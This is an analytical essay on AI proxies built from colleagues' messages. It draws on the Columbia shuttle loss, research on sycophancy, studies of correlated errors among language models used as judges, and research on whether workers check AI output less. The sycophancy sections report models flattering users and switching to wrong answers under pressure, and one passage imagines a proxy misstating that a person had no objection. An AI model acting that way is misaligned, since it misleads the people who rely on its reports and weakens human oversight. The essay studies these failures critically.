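The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how much of a person's dissent can be missing from the messages they sent. This account follows the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003). On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. NASA formed a team of engineers, co-led by Rodney Rocha, to assess the damage. The team could not judge the damage from the launch film and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which military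 satellites or telescopes might have provided.

On 21 January Rocha emailed a manager in his own engineering department to say that without better images the team's answers could range from acceptable to horrible, and to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance". Others made separate requests. The next morning Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, looked for someone with a formal requirement for the images, found nobody and stopped the effort to get them. The engineers needed the images to measure the danger, but couldn't get them without first showing that there was a danger.

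When Rocha learned that the programme was not asking for outside help, he wrote a much stronger email. He called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", warned of "potentially grave hazards" and cited NASA's safety posters, which told staff to speak up if something was not safe. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it. He later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

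Suppose NASA had built a proxy of Rocha from his sent messages. On the evening of 22 January, it could have reported that he wanted images and why, but it would have had no record that he considered the refusal irresponsible. If a manager had asked whether Rocha accepted the decision, the proxy might have answered that he had raised no further objection, because his sent mail contained none, even though he still disagreed.

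But a proxy might also have helped. Ham was trying to find out who needed the images, and Rocha had answered that question in his first email. If she had been able to ask the proxies of all the engineers on the assessment team, she could have found his plea within minutes. She would then have found it harder to conclude that nobody had a requirement, though she might still have refused.

On 24 January the engineers presented their analysis, including its uncertainties, to a manager, who then gave Ham's team a short spoken summary that left the uncertainties out. A program that condenses a person's records into a short file, as COLLEAGUE.SKILL does, could also lose that person's doubts, so it should list unresolved ones separately.

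Giving a proxy access to drafts would capture some emails like Rocha's. But people write such drafts partly because nobody else will read them. If they knew that a proxy might repeat an unsent complaint to their manager, many would stop writing their complaints down. A better rule would let the writer choose which drafts the proxy may use, and whether to attach the writer's name.

### The doubts people already keep to themselves

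Rocha's silence was not unusual. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Some worried about damaging a relationship or being punished, and others thought that speaking up would change nothing. The sample is too small to give a rate for all workplaces, but it shows that the colleagues a proxy might replace don't always speak up themselves.

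Psychological safety is the management scholar Amy Edmondson's name for a team's shared belief that people can speak up without being punished or humiliated. A team can have a lot of it under one manager and very little under the next. The standard for a proxy therefore depends on the team. A proxy of a confident engineer in an open team has to match someone who objects freely, while the standard is much lower in a frightened team, where people object less.

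A proxy has no salary, promotion or friendship to lose, so it could tell a director that the launch date is unrealistic when the person it represents would have nodded in agreement. Some participants in Hu and colleagues' workshops hoped for something similar. One manager said workers have requests they do not dare to make directly, and a worker in the same workshop imagined AI clones of managers as a safer way to raise concerns.

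People who are afraid to dissent also write cautiously. Their emails will be full of agreement, so a proxy built from those emails will tend to agree too. The teams that most need a proxy that dissents are therefore likely to have the worst material for building one. A proxy could still use facts that the person recorded without comment. For example, it could point out that three missed deadlines conflict with the new launch date.

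If a proxy objects in someone's name, the director may also hold the objection against that person. Leaving out the name protects them only if several people could have had the same doubt. A firm could reduce the risk by having a general assistant collect doubts from many people's records, with their permission, and report only those that appear in more than one person's. That would protect people in Rocha's position when colleagues share their concern, but it would omit any doubt that only one person has.

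### Sycophancy

Language models have a different weakness from frightened employees. They tend to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. This happens partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate answers higher when they agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

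*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 models. When people asked for advice about something they had done, the models endorsed their actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, even though these answers left them more convinced that they were right. *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) tested how three models responded when a user disputed their answers to maths and medical questions. The models yielded to the user in 58% of cases. Most of the time this led them to the right answer, but in 15% of all cases they switched to a wrong one.

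Newer models may do better, but the 2026 tests of false assumptions by Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest the problem remains. Kelly Monahan, who runs a workplace consulting firm, told Axios in *AI is making the workplace lonelier* that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, which she called "dangerous feedback to get at work". This was her opinion, and she had no measurements of proxies.

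Nobody seems to have published measurements of how closely a proxy's dissent matches the person's. Instructions to imitate a blunt engineer may counteract the model's usual politeness, but the user who builds or corrects the proxy might remove the engineer's sharper objections as unfair or out of character. Flattery is also more harmful under the engineer's name, because users value his praise more than a chatbot's.

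A firm can easily test for sycophancy. It could show the payments expert's proxy the same plan in two separate conversations, asking "I think 30 seconds is fine, do you agree?" in one and "I think 30 seconds is risky, do you agree?" in the other. A proxy that agrees both times is responding to the asker's opinion. If the firm repeated this with 50 plans, the share of verdicts that changed with the wording would show how far anyone can rely on the proxy's approval. The firm should also ask the real expert about each plan once, using each wording for half of the plans, because people give way to confident colleagues too.

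### Copies of the boss

When a proxy represents a manager, staff often consult it to find out what the manager will object to. Hu and colleagues explored this in six workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers, who wrote and discussed stories about AI clones of managers. The stories show what people hope for and fear, but not what such clones would do.

Participants saw ways a clone could pass bad news upward. One manager imagined it meeting small groups before a company assembly to find out what was bothering them, and a worker thought this would feel more like being heard than a survey does. But a worker drew a story in which the clone forgot a conversation she had had with her real manager. If employees wrongly assume that a warning they gave the clone reached their boss, they may not repeat it.

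Clones could also get the manager's objections wrong. One manager said that a lifetime of experience does not fit in a knowledge base, so a clone would sometimes say things the leader did not want. Another feared that a team would follow the clone's advice and then have to reverse course when the real manager overruled it. That would set the team back, but the manager would still have seen the work. The team would be in more danger if the clone approved a bad plan and the manager never looked at it.

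Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on a podcast in early 2026 that some teams had built a "Dara AI" and presented their work to it before presenting to him. He joked that his team would not let him see its code. According to HRD's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO*, he said that a slide deck has already been "beautifully honed" by the time it reaches him, and that staff use the clone to tune their preparation. So teams were already polishing their work in ordinary practice meetings before the clone existed.

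Rehearsal can catch mistakes early. If the clone asks how a new fee will affect drivers in small towns and the team doesn't know, they can find out before the meeting. Junior staff who never meet Khosrowshahi get some practice answering the kind of questions he asks. And because he still hears the presentation, he can apply his own judgment, including on recent events the clone has no information about. Slashdot's *Uber Employees Have Built an AI Clone of Their CEO* (2026) reports that he thinks executives will be replaceable only "when the models can learn in real-time".

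But a team can also respond to the clone's question by rewording the slide that prompted it. The clone then has no objection, but the weakness remains in the plan and Khosrowshahi is less likely to notice it. Repeated rehearsal makes this easier, even for a team that sincerely believes it has fixed the problem. Suppose the clone has a 30% chance of approving any one version of a flawed plan. If each attempt is independent, a team that presents up to five versions, stopping when one passes, has about an 83% chance of getting approval.

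The chief executive needs to know whether a team changed its plan or only its presentation, and he can't tell from the final slides. He could ask each team to attach the clone's three most serious objections from the first rehearsal, with a sentence on how the team responded to each. He would then see the question about small towns even if the team had removed the slide that prompted it. Khosrowshahi could also review a few randomly chosen first drafts each month and compare his objections with the clone's. Uber would then learn which flaws the clone misses and which ones are no longer visible after rehearsal.

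## Can more frequent consultation make up for a weaker check?

Uber's teams can rehearse with "Dara AI" as often as they like, but few of them could get that much of Khosrowshahi's time. The best quantitative argument for proxies is that a proxy that misses more mistakes than a colleague would can still catch more in total if people consult it much more often. The argument is weaker for mistakes that the proxy would miss every time.

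### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a firm makes 1,000 errors in a year, spread evenly across its decisions. Before the firm introduces AI proxies, employees consult a colleague on 30% of decisions, and the colleague catches half of the errors in those decisions. Colleagues therefore catch 150 errors, or 15% of the total (30% × 50%).

Once the firm has proxies, employees consult one on 90% of decisions and a colleague on only 5%. But proxies can't catch 60% of the errors, such as those involving facts nobody wrote down. They catch half of the rest.

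- **Visible errors (400):** Proxies catch 90% × 50% = 45%, or 180. Colleagues catch 5% × 50% = 2.5% of the remaining 220, or about 6.
- **Invisible errors (600):** Proxies catch none. Colleagues catch 2.5%, or 15.

| Errors caught | Visible to proxies (400) | Invisible to proxies (600) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before proxies | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| With proxies | 186 | 15 | 201 |

The total share of errors caught rises from 15% to about 20%, so by this measure the firm is better off. But among errors that proxies can't detect, such as the mistake about the timeout, the share caught falls from 15% to 2.5%.

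### Where the advantage ends

The calculation treats the checks as independent, so a colleague is as likely to catch an error the proxy missed as any other error. If colleagues still catch a share h of all errors, the total share caught is h + (1 − h)(1 − b)cq. Here b is the share of errors invisible to proxies, c is the share of decisions on which employees consult a proxy, and q is the share of visible errors the proxy catches when consulted. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows the value at which the new total drops to the old one.

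| Assumption | In the example | Proxies do worse overall if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Errors invisible to proxies | 60% | above 72% |
| Decisions on which employees consult a proxy | 90% | below 64% |
| Visible errors a proxy catches when consulted | 50% | below 36% |
| Errors in the 30% of decisions that used to reach a colleague | 30% | above 42% |
| Average cost of an invisible error, compared with a visible one | the same | above 1.7 times |

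The last two assumptions in the table are the most likely to fail. People usually ask for help when they are unsure, so the decisions they ask about probably contain more than their share of errors. If the 30% of decisions that used to reach a colleague contained over 42% of the errors, colleagues alone would have caught more errors than the new arrangement does. This assumes that the 5% of decisions still reaching a colleague are as error-prone as the original 30%. Invisible errors may also do more harm than average. A clash between two teams' plans, such as the one that would have charged customers twice, is easy to leave out of the records and damaging if discovered late.

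The example also assumes that employees act on every correct warning. The proxy would lose its advantage if they ignored about 29% of its correct warnings.

How far people stop asking colleagues would have to be measured, but the share of errors caught depends on it less than one might expect. If employees never consulted a colleague again, the firm would still catch 18% of its errors. If they consulted colleagues on 30% of decisions and also used proxies, it would catch about 30%, including 15% of the invisible ones.

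A simulation of American food-assistance payments gives a similar result. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares human review of only the cases that AI flags with a combined approach, in which unflagged cases can still receive ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases and 25 with the combined approach. When it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. More jurisdictions therefore reached the target with the combined approach at the 60% rate than by reviewing only flagged cases at the 100% rate, because there were some errors the AI could not detect.

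### Why a second proxy adds less than a second person

A firm might hope to make up for a weak proxy by having employees consult several. Suppose a share b of errors is invisible to the model that all the proxies run on, and each proxy independently catches a share q of the rest. The chance that n proxies all miss a visible error is (1 − q)^n, so together they catch

(1 − b)(1 − (1 − q)^n)

of all errors. This never exceeds 1 − b, however many proxies there are. The next table keeps b at 60% and q at 50%, and assumes that employees consult every checker on every decision. For a fair comparison, each person also catches only 20% of errors, but independently and of both kinds.

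| Number of checkers | Proxies on one model | Independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 36% |
| 3 | 35% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |

Shared blind spots can matter even with a single proxy if the engineer drafted her plan with the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI that reviews AI-written code. If the writer and the reviewer each miss 30% of errors, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, and 30% when they miss the same ones.

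### Do different models make different mistakes?

Correlated errors are mistakes that several checkers make on the same cases, so a second check adds little. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured them in more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

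Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

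Newer models still often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker open models made the panel's errors more independent. But on one of the two datasets, the three strong models' majority vote was more accurate without them, so a firm should not choose a worse model merely because it is different.

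Researchers often convert such correlations into an effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their error correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that even 32 models supplied only about two effective votes on similar tasks.

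Effective votes describe a majority decision, but one good objection can be enough to catch a mistake. What matters then is how many errors every checker misses, and correlations between pairs do not reveal this. Suppose two firms each have three checkers, A, B and C, who face four errors:

| | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 3 | Error 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who misses it at the first firm | A and B | A and C | B and C | Nobody |
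| Who misses it at the second firm | A, B and C | A | B | C |

At both firms, each checker misses two errors, and each pair of checkers has one miss in common. The pairwise correlations are identical, but the first firm catches every error and the second misses one.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures how often every model fails on the same question. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations implied, though some of those could be errors in the answer key. Question format also mattered. All the models failed on 10 of 79 science questions when they had to write their own answers, but there were no such shared failures when the questions were multiple-choice. Questions to a colleague's proxy are usually open-ended too.

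Tests with planted errors come closer to the work of a proxy. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, but running the same model again found nothing new. Litvak had created all seven of the missed errors by deleting something the paper needed. The best system also made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't identify a planted error were correct. An engineer who received 50 comments on a plan might well overlook the one that mattered.

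Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model caught 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's best model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found no such benefit with smaller open models, where an auditor from another model family was no more independent of the original judge than one from the same family. A firm should therefore test a second model on its own planted errors before relying on it.

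### Can personas supply the diversity?

Proxies of different colleagues may run on one model but have different instructions, which might make their mistakes differ. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested this by having GPT-5.5 judge whether evidence supported a claim while playing a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The advocate's and the expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86. The skeptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's, at 0.52 overall and 0.29 on one dataset. Ji then tried seven rewrites of the roles on 120 claims, and GPT-5.5 misjudged 49 of them under the original roles and every rewrite.

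Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, gave personas to 23 small open models. Personas generally lowered accuracy, but less in teams with very different personas than in teams with near-identical ones. First answers disagreed no more often in the teams with varied personas. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) tried to use the concepts in a set of answers to identify the model and persona that produced them. It identified the model 88% of the time and the persona only 10% of the time, although the persona was easier to recognize when the model was held constant. Even the detailed twins that Peng and colleagues built stayed close to the model's defaults.

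Instructions about what to look for seem more promising than instructions about whom to imitate. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that 12 prompts aimed at different aspects of a proof produced less correlated votes than one prompt repeated 12 times. In a package like COLLEAGUE.SKILL's, the capability file, which contains review criteria and rules of thumb, is therefore more likely to add diversity than the file on the colleague's manner.

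Ji's three roles also read the same evidence, while two colleagues' proxies have different records, which could help them catch more errors. Suppose the model misses 20% of errors whatever it reads, and each proxy's records cover a random half of the rest. If a proxy catches half of the errors its records cover, one proxy catches 20% of all errors. Two catch 35%, compared with 30% if they had the same records. As more proxies are added, the most they can catch is 80% with different records, compared with 40% with the same records. The gain would be smaller for teammates who read the same messages, and no proxy would have access to a fact that nobody wrote down.

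### People share blind spots too

Real colleagues are less independent than the people in the earlier table. Colleagues who had the same training, work for the same employer and sit in the same meetings will often overlook the same things. If the ten people all missed the same 30% of errors, and each still caught 20% of all errors, together they would catch 68% instead of 89%.

Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. The estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, and they were not colleagues. Team members who trained together could be much less independent.

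People and models seem to fail on different cases. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models judged whether images offered as legal evidence were synthetic. The correlation between any two models' correct answers was 0.66 to 0.84, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found a similar division in comments on research papers, where AI listed many technical problems and human reviewers focused on higher-level judgments.

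A first proxy could therefore add more to a close-knit payments team than another team member would, particularly on technical details in the records. A second proxy running on the same model would probably add less than someone from the checkout team, who would know about the 15-second limit.

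## Do people check less and ask colleagues less once AI answers?

The calculation that favoured proxies left out the engineer's checking and assumed how often she would still ask a colleague, but a proxy could change both. If she reads its answers less critically than she would read other software's output, more of its mistakes get through. If its answers satisfy her, she may never ask the person who knows about the checkout page. Most of the available studies of these effects concern general AI systems, so they apply to proxies only indirectly.

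### What a job title does to checking

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether managers review a document differently when they believe an "AI employee" wrote it. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organization chart lists AI agents. About a week later, 857 of them returned for the experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check.

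Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budgets with planted errors. All three groups got the same documents, and only the introduction differed. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's chart. The third read that the drafts came from Alex, a recently hired human in the same position.

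Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers in the tool group caught 41% of the planted errors, and the other two groups did about as well. The label did matter among managers whose own organizations already list AI agents:

| Managers whose organizations list AI agents | "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 37% | down 7 points |
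| Flagged passages that really were errors | 70% | down 8 points |
| Combined accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | down 0.07, or 16% |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | up 22 points, or 44% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | up 8 points |

The human label produced no comparable fall in accuracy, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the result. Wiles and colleagues think the AI label has this effect only where people find it believable. People in a firm with no AI on its org chart would have little reason to find "ALEX-3" believable.

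In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles compares the label "employee" to giving a spreadsheet a name. People who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think they made it, but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may start to think Steve made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass gives a real example from a manager whose organization has an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

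The subgroup result needs some caution. If managers whose organization charts include AI also made up 23% of the experiment's participants, there were only about 60 of them for each label. The label's effect on the accuracy score differed by 0.084 between these managers and the rest, but the range of uncertainty runs from about 0.01 to 0.16. The public part of the study's registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), does not mention a comparison by organization chart, and the detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm that the researchers planned this comparison in advance.

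Wiles and colleagues also randomized the label, but not whether an organization listed AI agents on its chart. Organizations that list them tend to be larger and keener on AI, so something else about those organizations might explain why their managers reacted differently. The researchers did not find the same pattern when they looked at daily AI users, technology firms and large firms, which makes those three explanations less likely.

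### Where the 18% comes from

*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the fall as 18% instead of 16%. This Boston Consulting Group page summarizes the researchers' article in Harvard Business Review. Several of the researchers work at the firm.

The 16% and 18% figures probably measure different things. The 16% is a fall in the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of planted errors a manager caught) and precision (the share of flagged passages that were errors). If a budget has ten errors and a manager flags six passages, four of them correctly, recall is 40%, precision is 67% and F1 is 0.5. Recall fell by 7.1 percentage points, which is 18% or 19% of its starting level, depending on how one calculates that level. This is consistent with BCG's phrase "18% fewer errors", though BCG does not explain the figure.

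A more serious difference is that BCG's summary describes a study of more than 1,200 managers without saying that the fall appeared only in the subgroup. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports the fall as a result for all the managers. A firm that has never put AI on its organization chart could easily conclude from these accounts that a name alone will make its managers careless, which the experiment did not find.

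### Passing it on to someone else

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that the extra requests for review amounted to "people sort of passing the buck". The experiment allows a kinder interpretation. Nearly everyone wanted another review when there was no penalty for asking. The researchers had expected this, so they had planned to ask again with a stake. Managers who then asked for a review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half.

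Most managers caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking for help was usually the right choice. Among managers with AI on the chart, those who saw the AI employee label noticed fewer errors, but the label made their decisions about asking for help match their actual performance more often, by about 17 percentage points.

By a rough calculation, the extra requests for help could make up for the weaker first reviews. Suppose every second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the first one missed. With the tool label, the first reviewers catch 37% of errors and half of them ask for help, so together the reviewers catch about 49%. With the AI employee label, the first reviewers catch 30% of errors, but 72% of them ask for help, so the total is also about 49%. This takes 22 more reviews for every 100 managers.

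This depends on the second reviewer being available and reading carefully. If that reviewer also sees the AI employee label and works at a firm with AI on its org chart, they may catch fewer errors too. An engineer who gets a quick answer from a proxy usually has no second reviewer, unless the firm requires one before she changes the setting.

### From a job title to a colleague's name

Like a proxy, ALEX-3 is an AI system that a firm presents as something more like a colleague, and it gives people somebody else to blame. Bloor Research, which offers a digital twin to every new employee, has made its twins about as official as an AI agent on an organization chart. A proxy that one engineer builds from chat logs in an afternoon is much less official, so its label might have less effect.

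But ALEX-3 was the manager's subordinate, and checking a subordinate's draft is part of a manager's job. The engineer asks the payments expert's proxy because the expert knows more about payments than she does, so she may check it less than the managers checked ALEX-3. The result for the human label offers only limited reassurance, because Alex was a recent hire, while the expert has given good advice for years.

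The managers in the experiment were also told to look for errors. The engineer is trying to fix failing payments, and nobody has told her that the answer may contain a mistake. She may ordinarily check less than the managers did under any label.

Responsibility also works differently with a proxy, because it has a real person's name on it, whereas nobody can discipline ALEX-3. The engineer may feel less responsible for the 30-second setting because she thinks the expert shares responsibility for it, although he never saw her question. Her colleagues, however, may hold her more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with AI can lead others to see that employee as the main person responsible.

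Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each AI agent a human owner who answers for its work, and setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. If a proxy's owner were the person it represents, which is the obvious choice, he would have to answer for advice he has never seen. It would be fairer to make the engineer responsible for her change to the timeout, and someone else, possibly the expert, responsible for keeping the proxy's files accurate.

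### Why a better proxy can mean less checking

Someone who feels fully responsible may still stop checking because it no longer seems worth the time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models this as a rational choice by a worker who puts in the effort of checking but doesn't bear all the harm from a mistake. In the model, a tiny difference in how well people can check leads some to keep checking and others to stop. Also in the model, some workers' results get worse for their employer even when the AI improves.

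For example, suppose a check takes the engineer 10 minutes and finds 60% of wrong answers, and each wrong answer she acts on leads to 200 minutes of repairs for her. She checks only if checking saves her more time than it takes.

| | Proxy is wrong 10% of the time | Proxy is wrong 8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average repair time a check saves her | 12 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| Does she check? | Yes | No |
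| Wrong answers she acts on | 4% | 8% |

The proxy improves, but the share of wrong answers she acts on doubles. A teammate whose checks find 80% of wrong answers would keep checking the improved proxy, because each check would save him 12.8 minutes, and he would act on a wrong answer only 1.6% of the time. If a wrong answer harms the firm ten times as much as it harms her, the firm would benefit from both of them checking in every case.

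Real people do not calculate like this, but the example suggests two remedies. A firm can make checking quicker, for example by linking an answer to the setting's history, or it can require a check where a mistake would be serious. If the firm does neither, telling people that the proxy has become more accurate could do harm.

Many people expect, or can at least imagine, that workers will stop checking AI. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) classifies thousands of scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work, and 1,420 (17%) describe workers who stop questioning, checking or independently judging what an agent produces. Because the scenarios describe what might go wrong, they don't measure how often workers actually stop checking.

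### Do people still want a colleague's help afterwards?

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, studied whether using AI on a task changes how much people want a colleague's feedback. They recruited 248 US knowledge workers who used AI at work at least a few times a week. Each person read roughly ten scenarios in which they had worked on something either alone or with AI and had a presentation due the same day. They rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. This produced 2,444 usable ratings.

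On average, using AI lowered the intention to seek help by 0.24 points. That is about as much as if one answer in four had moved down by one step. The fall varied with the task:

| Task | Change after using AI |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming: coming up with ideas | −0.41 |
| Proofing: getting feedback on the work | −0.26 |
| Assurance: having someone confirm one's view | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Search: finding information | −0.12 (not significant) |

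Of these tasks, proofing is the closest to catching errors. Losing colleagues' help with brainstorming may also matter, since a colleague who suggests another approach sometimes reveals that the first one rests on a mistake. The small change for search suggests that people may not give up much contact with colleagues when AI looks up facts for them. They were already least inclined to ask colleagues for facts.

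These changes are modest. Average ratings for the four tasks ranged from 3.62 to 3.97 out of 5, so people generally still leaned towards asking. One participant said colleagues' help was still valuable, but "I would, however, need it less". After using AI, junior workers were about half a point less inclined than managers to seek help. This comparison wasn't randomized, but it matters because juniors' mistakes are often ones a more experienced colleague could catch.

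The result matters even for firms that want staff to consult a proxy before the person, as Jeremy Allaire does at Circle. People in the scenarios intended to ask their colleague less even though the colleague was still available. A proxy introduced as a first step could gradually replace asking the colleague, without a change in the firm's policy.

One AI assistant in the scenarios was fairly close to a proxy because it could draw on internal documents, past projects and team messages. People who imagined using it were about as willing to seek help as people who imagined using a general assistant (a difference of 0.03 points), so access to company records did not make colleagues seem less necessary. But the assistant did not answer in a colleague's name, and participants only read a description of it.

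Chow and colleagues measured intentions, not behaviour. People who say they would ask a colleague might not bother when the presentation is due in an hour, and others might ask when the AI's answer looks odd. Participants also had to be reasonably trusting of AI to take part, so the results may not apply to more sceptical workers.

Chow and colleagues also suggest, though they did not test it, that people may come to see a colleague's "I don't know" as a failing because AI nearly always produces an answer. Yet "I don't know" is often useful, because it prompts the asker to think again or ask someone else.

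### Asking where others can see

Intentions to seek help were 0.31 points lower in scenarios where the worker talked to the AI privately than in those where colleagues could see the conversation in a shared workspace. The design gave the two kinds of scenario roughly equal weight, so the results imply that, compared with working without AI, private use lowered these intentions by about 0.4 points and visible use by about 0.1.

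Participants said a shared conversation saved them from explaining the problem from scratch and showed that they had already tried to solve it. They also didn't have to worry about revealing that they had used AI, because everyone knew.

For a proxy, this would mean letting the engineer ask her question in the payments team's channel and having the proxy reply there. Several people would then have the chance to object, unlike with a log that only the represented person reads. Someone from the checkout team could mention the 15-second limit while the expert is still on leave. But that person would have to follow the payments channel, and might assume somebody else would speak up if 30 seconds were dangerous.

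Visibility also creates work for colleagues. Chow and colleagues point out that people can easily tag someone at the end of a long AI exchange and leave them to work out what the problem is. The proxy could instead post a short request with the engineer's question, her reason for asking and the date of the record its answer is based on.

In the scenarios, participants could not choose whether their conversation was visible. Real employees may take embarrassing questions to a private chat with another AI. A firm could therefore let them consult the proxy privately, except about systems where mistakes are expensive, such as payments.

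### What people in real workplaces report

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Staff now went to Claude first with many questions they used to take to colleagues. One employee said that 80% to 90% of their questions now go to Claude, but also that they ask "way more questions" than before.

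The number of questions colleagues receive depends on how many an employee asks in total and what share goes to Claude. If 80% go to Claude, the employee has to ask five times as many questions as before for colleagues to receive the same number, or ten times as many if 90% do. Another employee said they depended on their team 80% less, but that "the last 20% is crucial" and they still talk to people about it.

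This division of labour, with Claude handling routine questions and colleagues handling difficult ones, seems sensible as long as people can tell which questions are difficult. The engineer's timeout question seemed simple, and she would probably have put it among the 80%.

About half of the employees reported no change in how their teams collaborated. One senior engineer regretted that junior staff came with fewer questions, but added that they got better answers and learned faster. If the engineer is right, some of the lost conversations were a poor way to get information. The engineer may still have lost a chance to hear what the juniors were planning.

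The study found less evidence that people had stopped checking. More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude, and many described checking its output, especially when mistakes would be serious. But trust grew with use. One engineer compared this to his trust in Google Maps, which he had first used only on unfamiliar routes and now followed on his daily commute. Others worried that relying on Claude would weaken the skills they needed to supervise it.

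Anthropic also analysed 200,000 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input roughly doubled. People were steering Claude less, but the transcripts don't show whether they also checked its work less carefully at the end.

The people in this study worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their answers were not anonymous. Many had volunteered, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. They used models that Anthropic has since replaced with much more capable ones, so staff may now ask colleagues even less.

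*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) also describes partial substitution, at a company with an AI system for personnel questions. Employees moved between the AI, older software, documents, coworkers and human-resources staff, depending on how important the task was and how unsure they felt. The study also warns that people may skip checks because the company has approved the system and they extend their trust in the company to the system's answers. The same could easily happen with an official proxy.

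*From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes a greater loss where AI schedules work or allocates resources. Workers lost some of their opportunities to question their managers, negotiate exceptions and learn from them. One participant said, "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers". This AI gave people instructions, whereas they choose to consult a proxy. A proxy of a manager could have a similar effect if staff treated its answers as orders.

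Some evidence suggests that people who use AI more have more contact with colleagues. Chow and colleagues cite research in which people who often used AI at work felt a greater need for company and helped their colleagues more. They also cite a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more with AI sought less help. Both can be true, because a person can offer more help while asking for less. But an engineer who does this still misses what a colleague would have told her about her own plan if she had asked.

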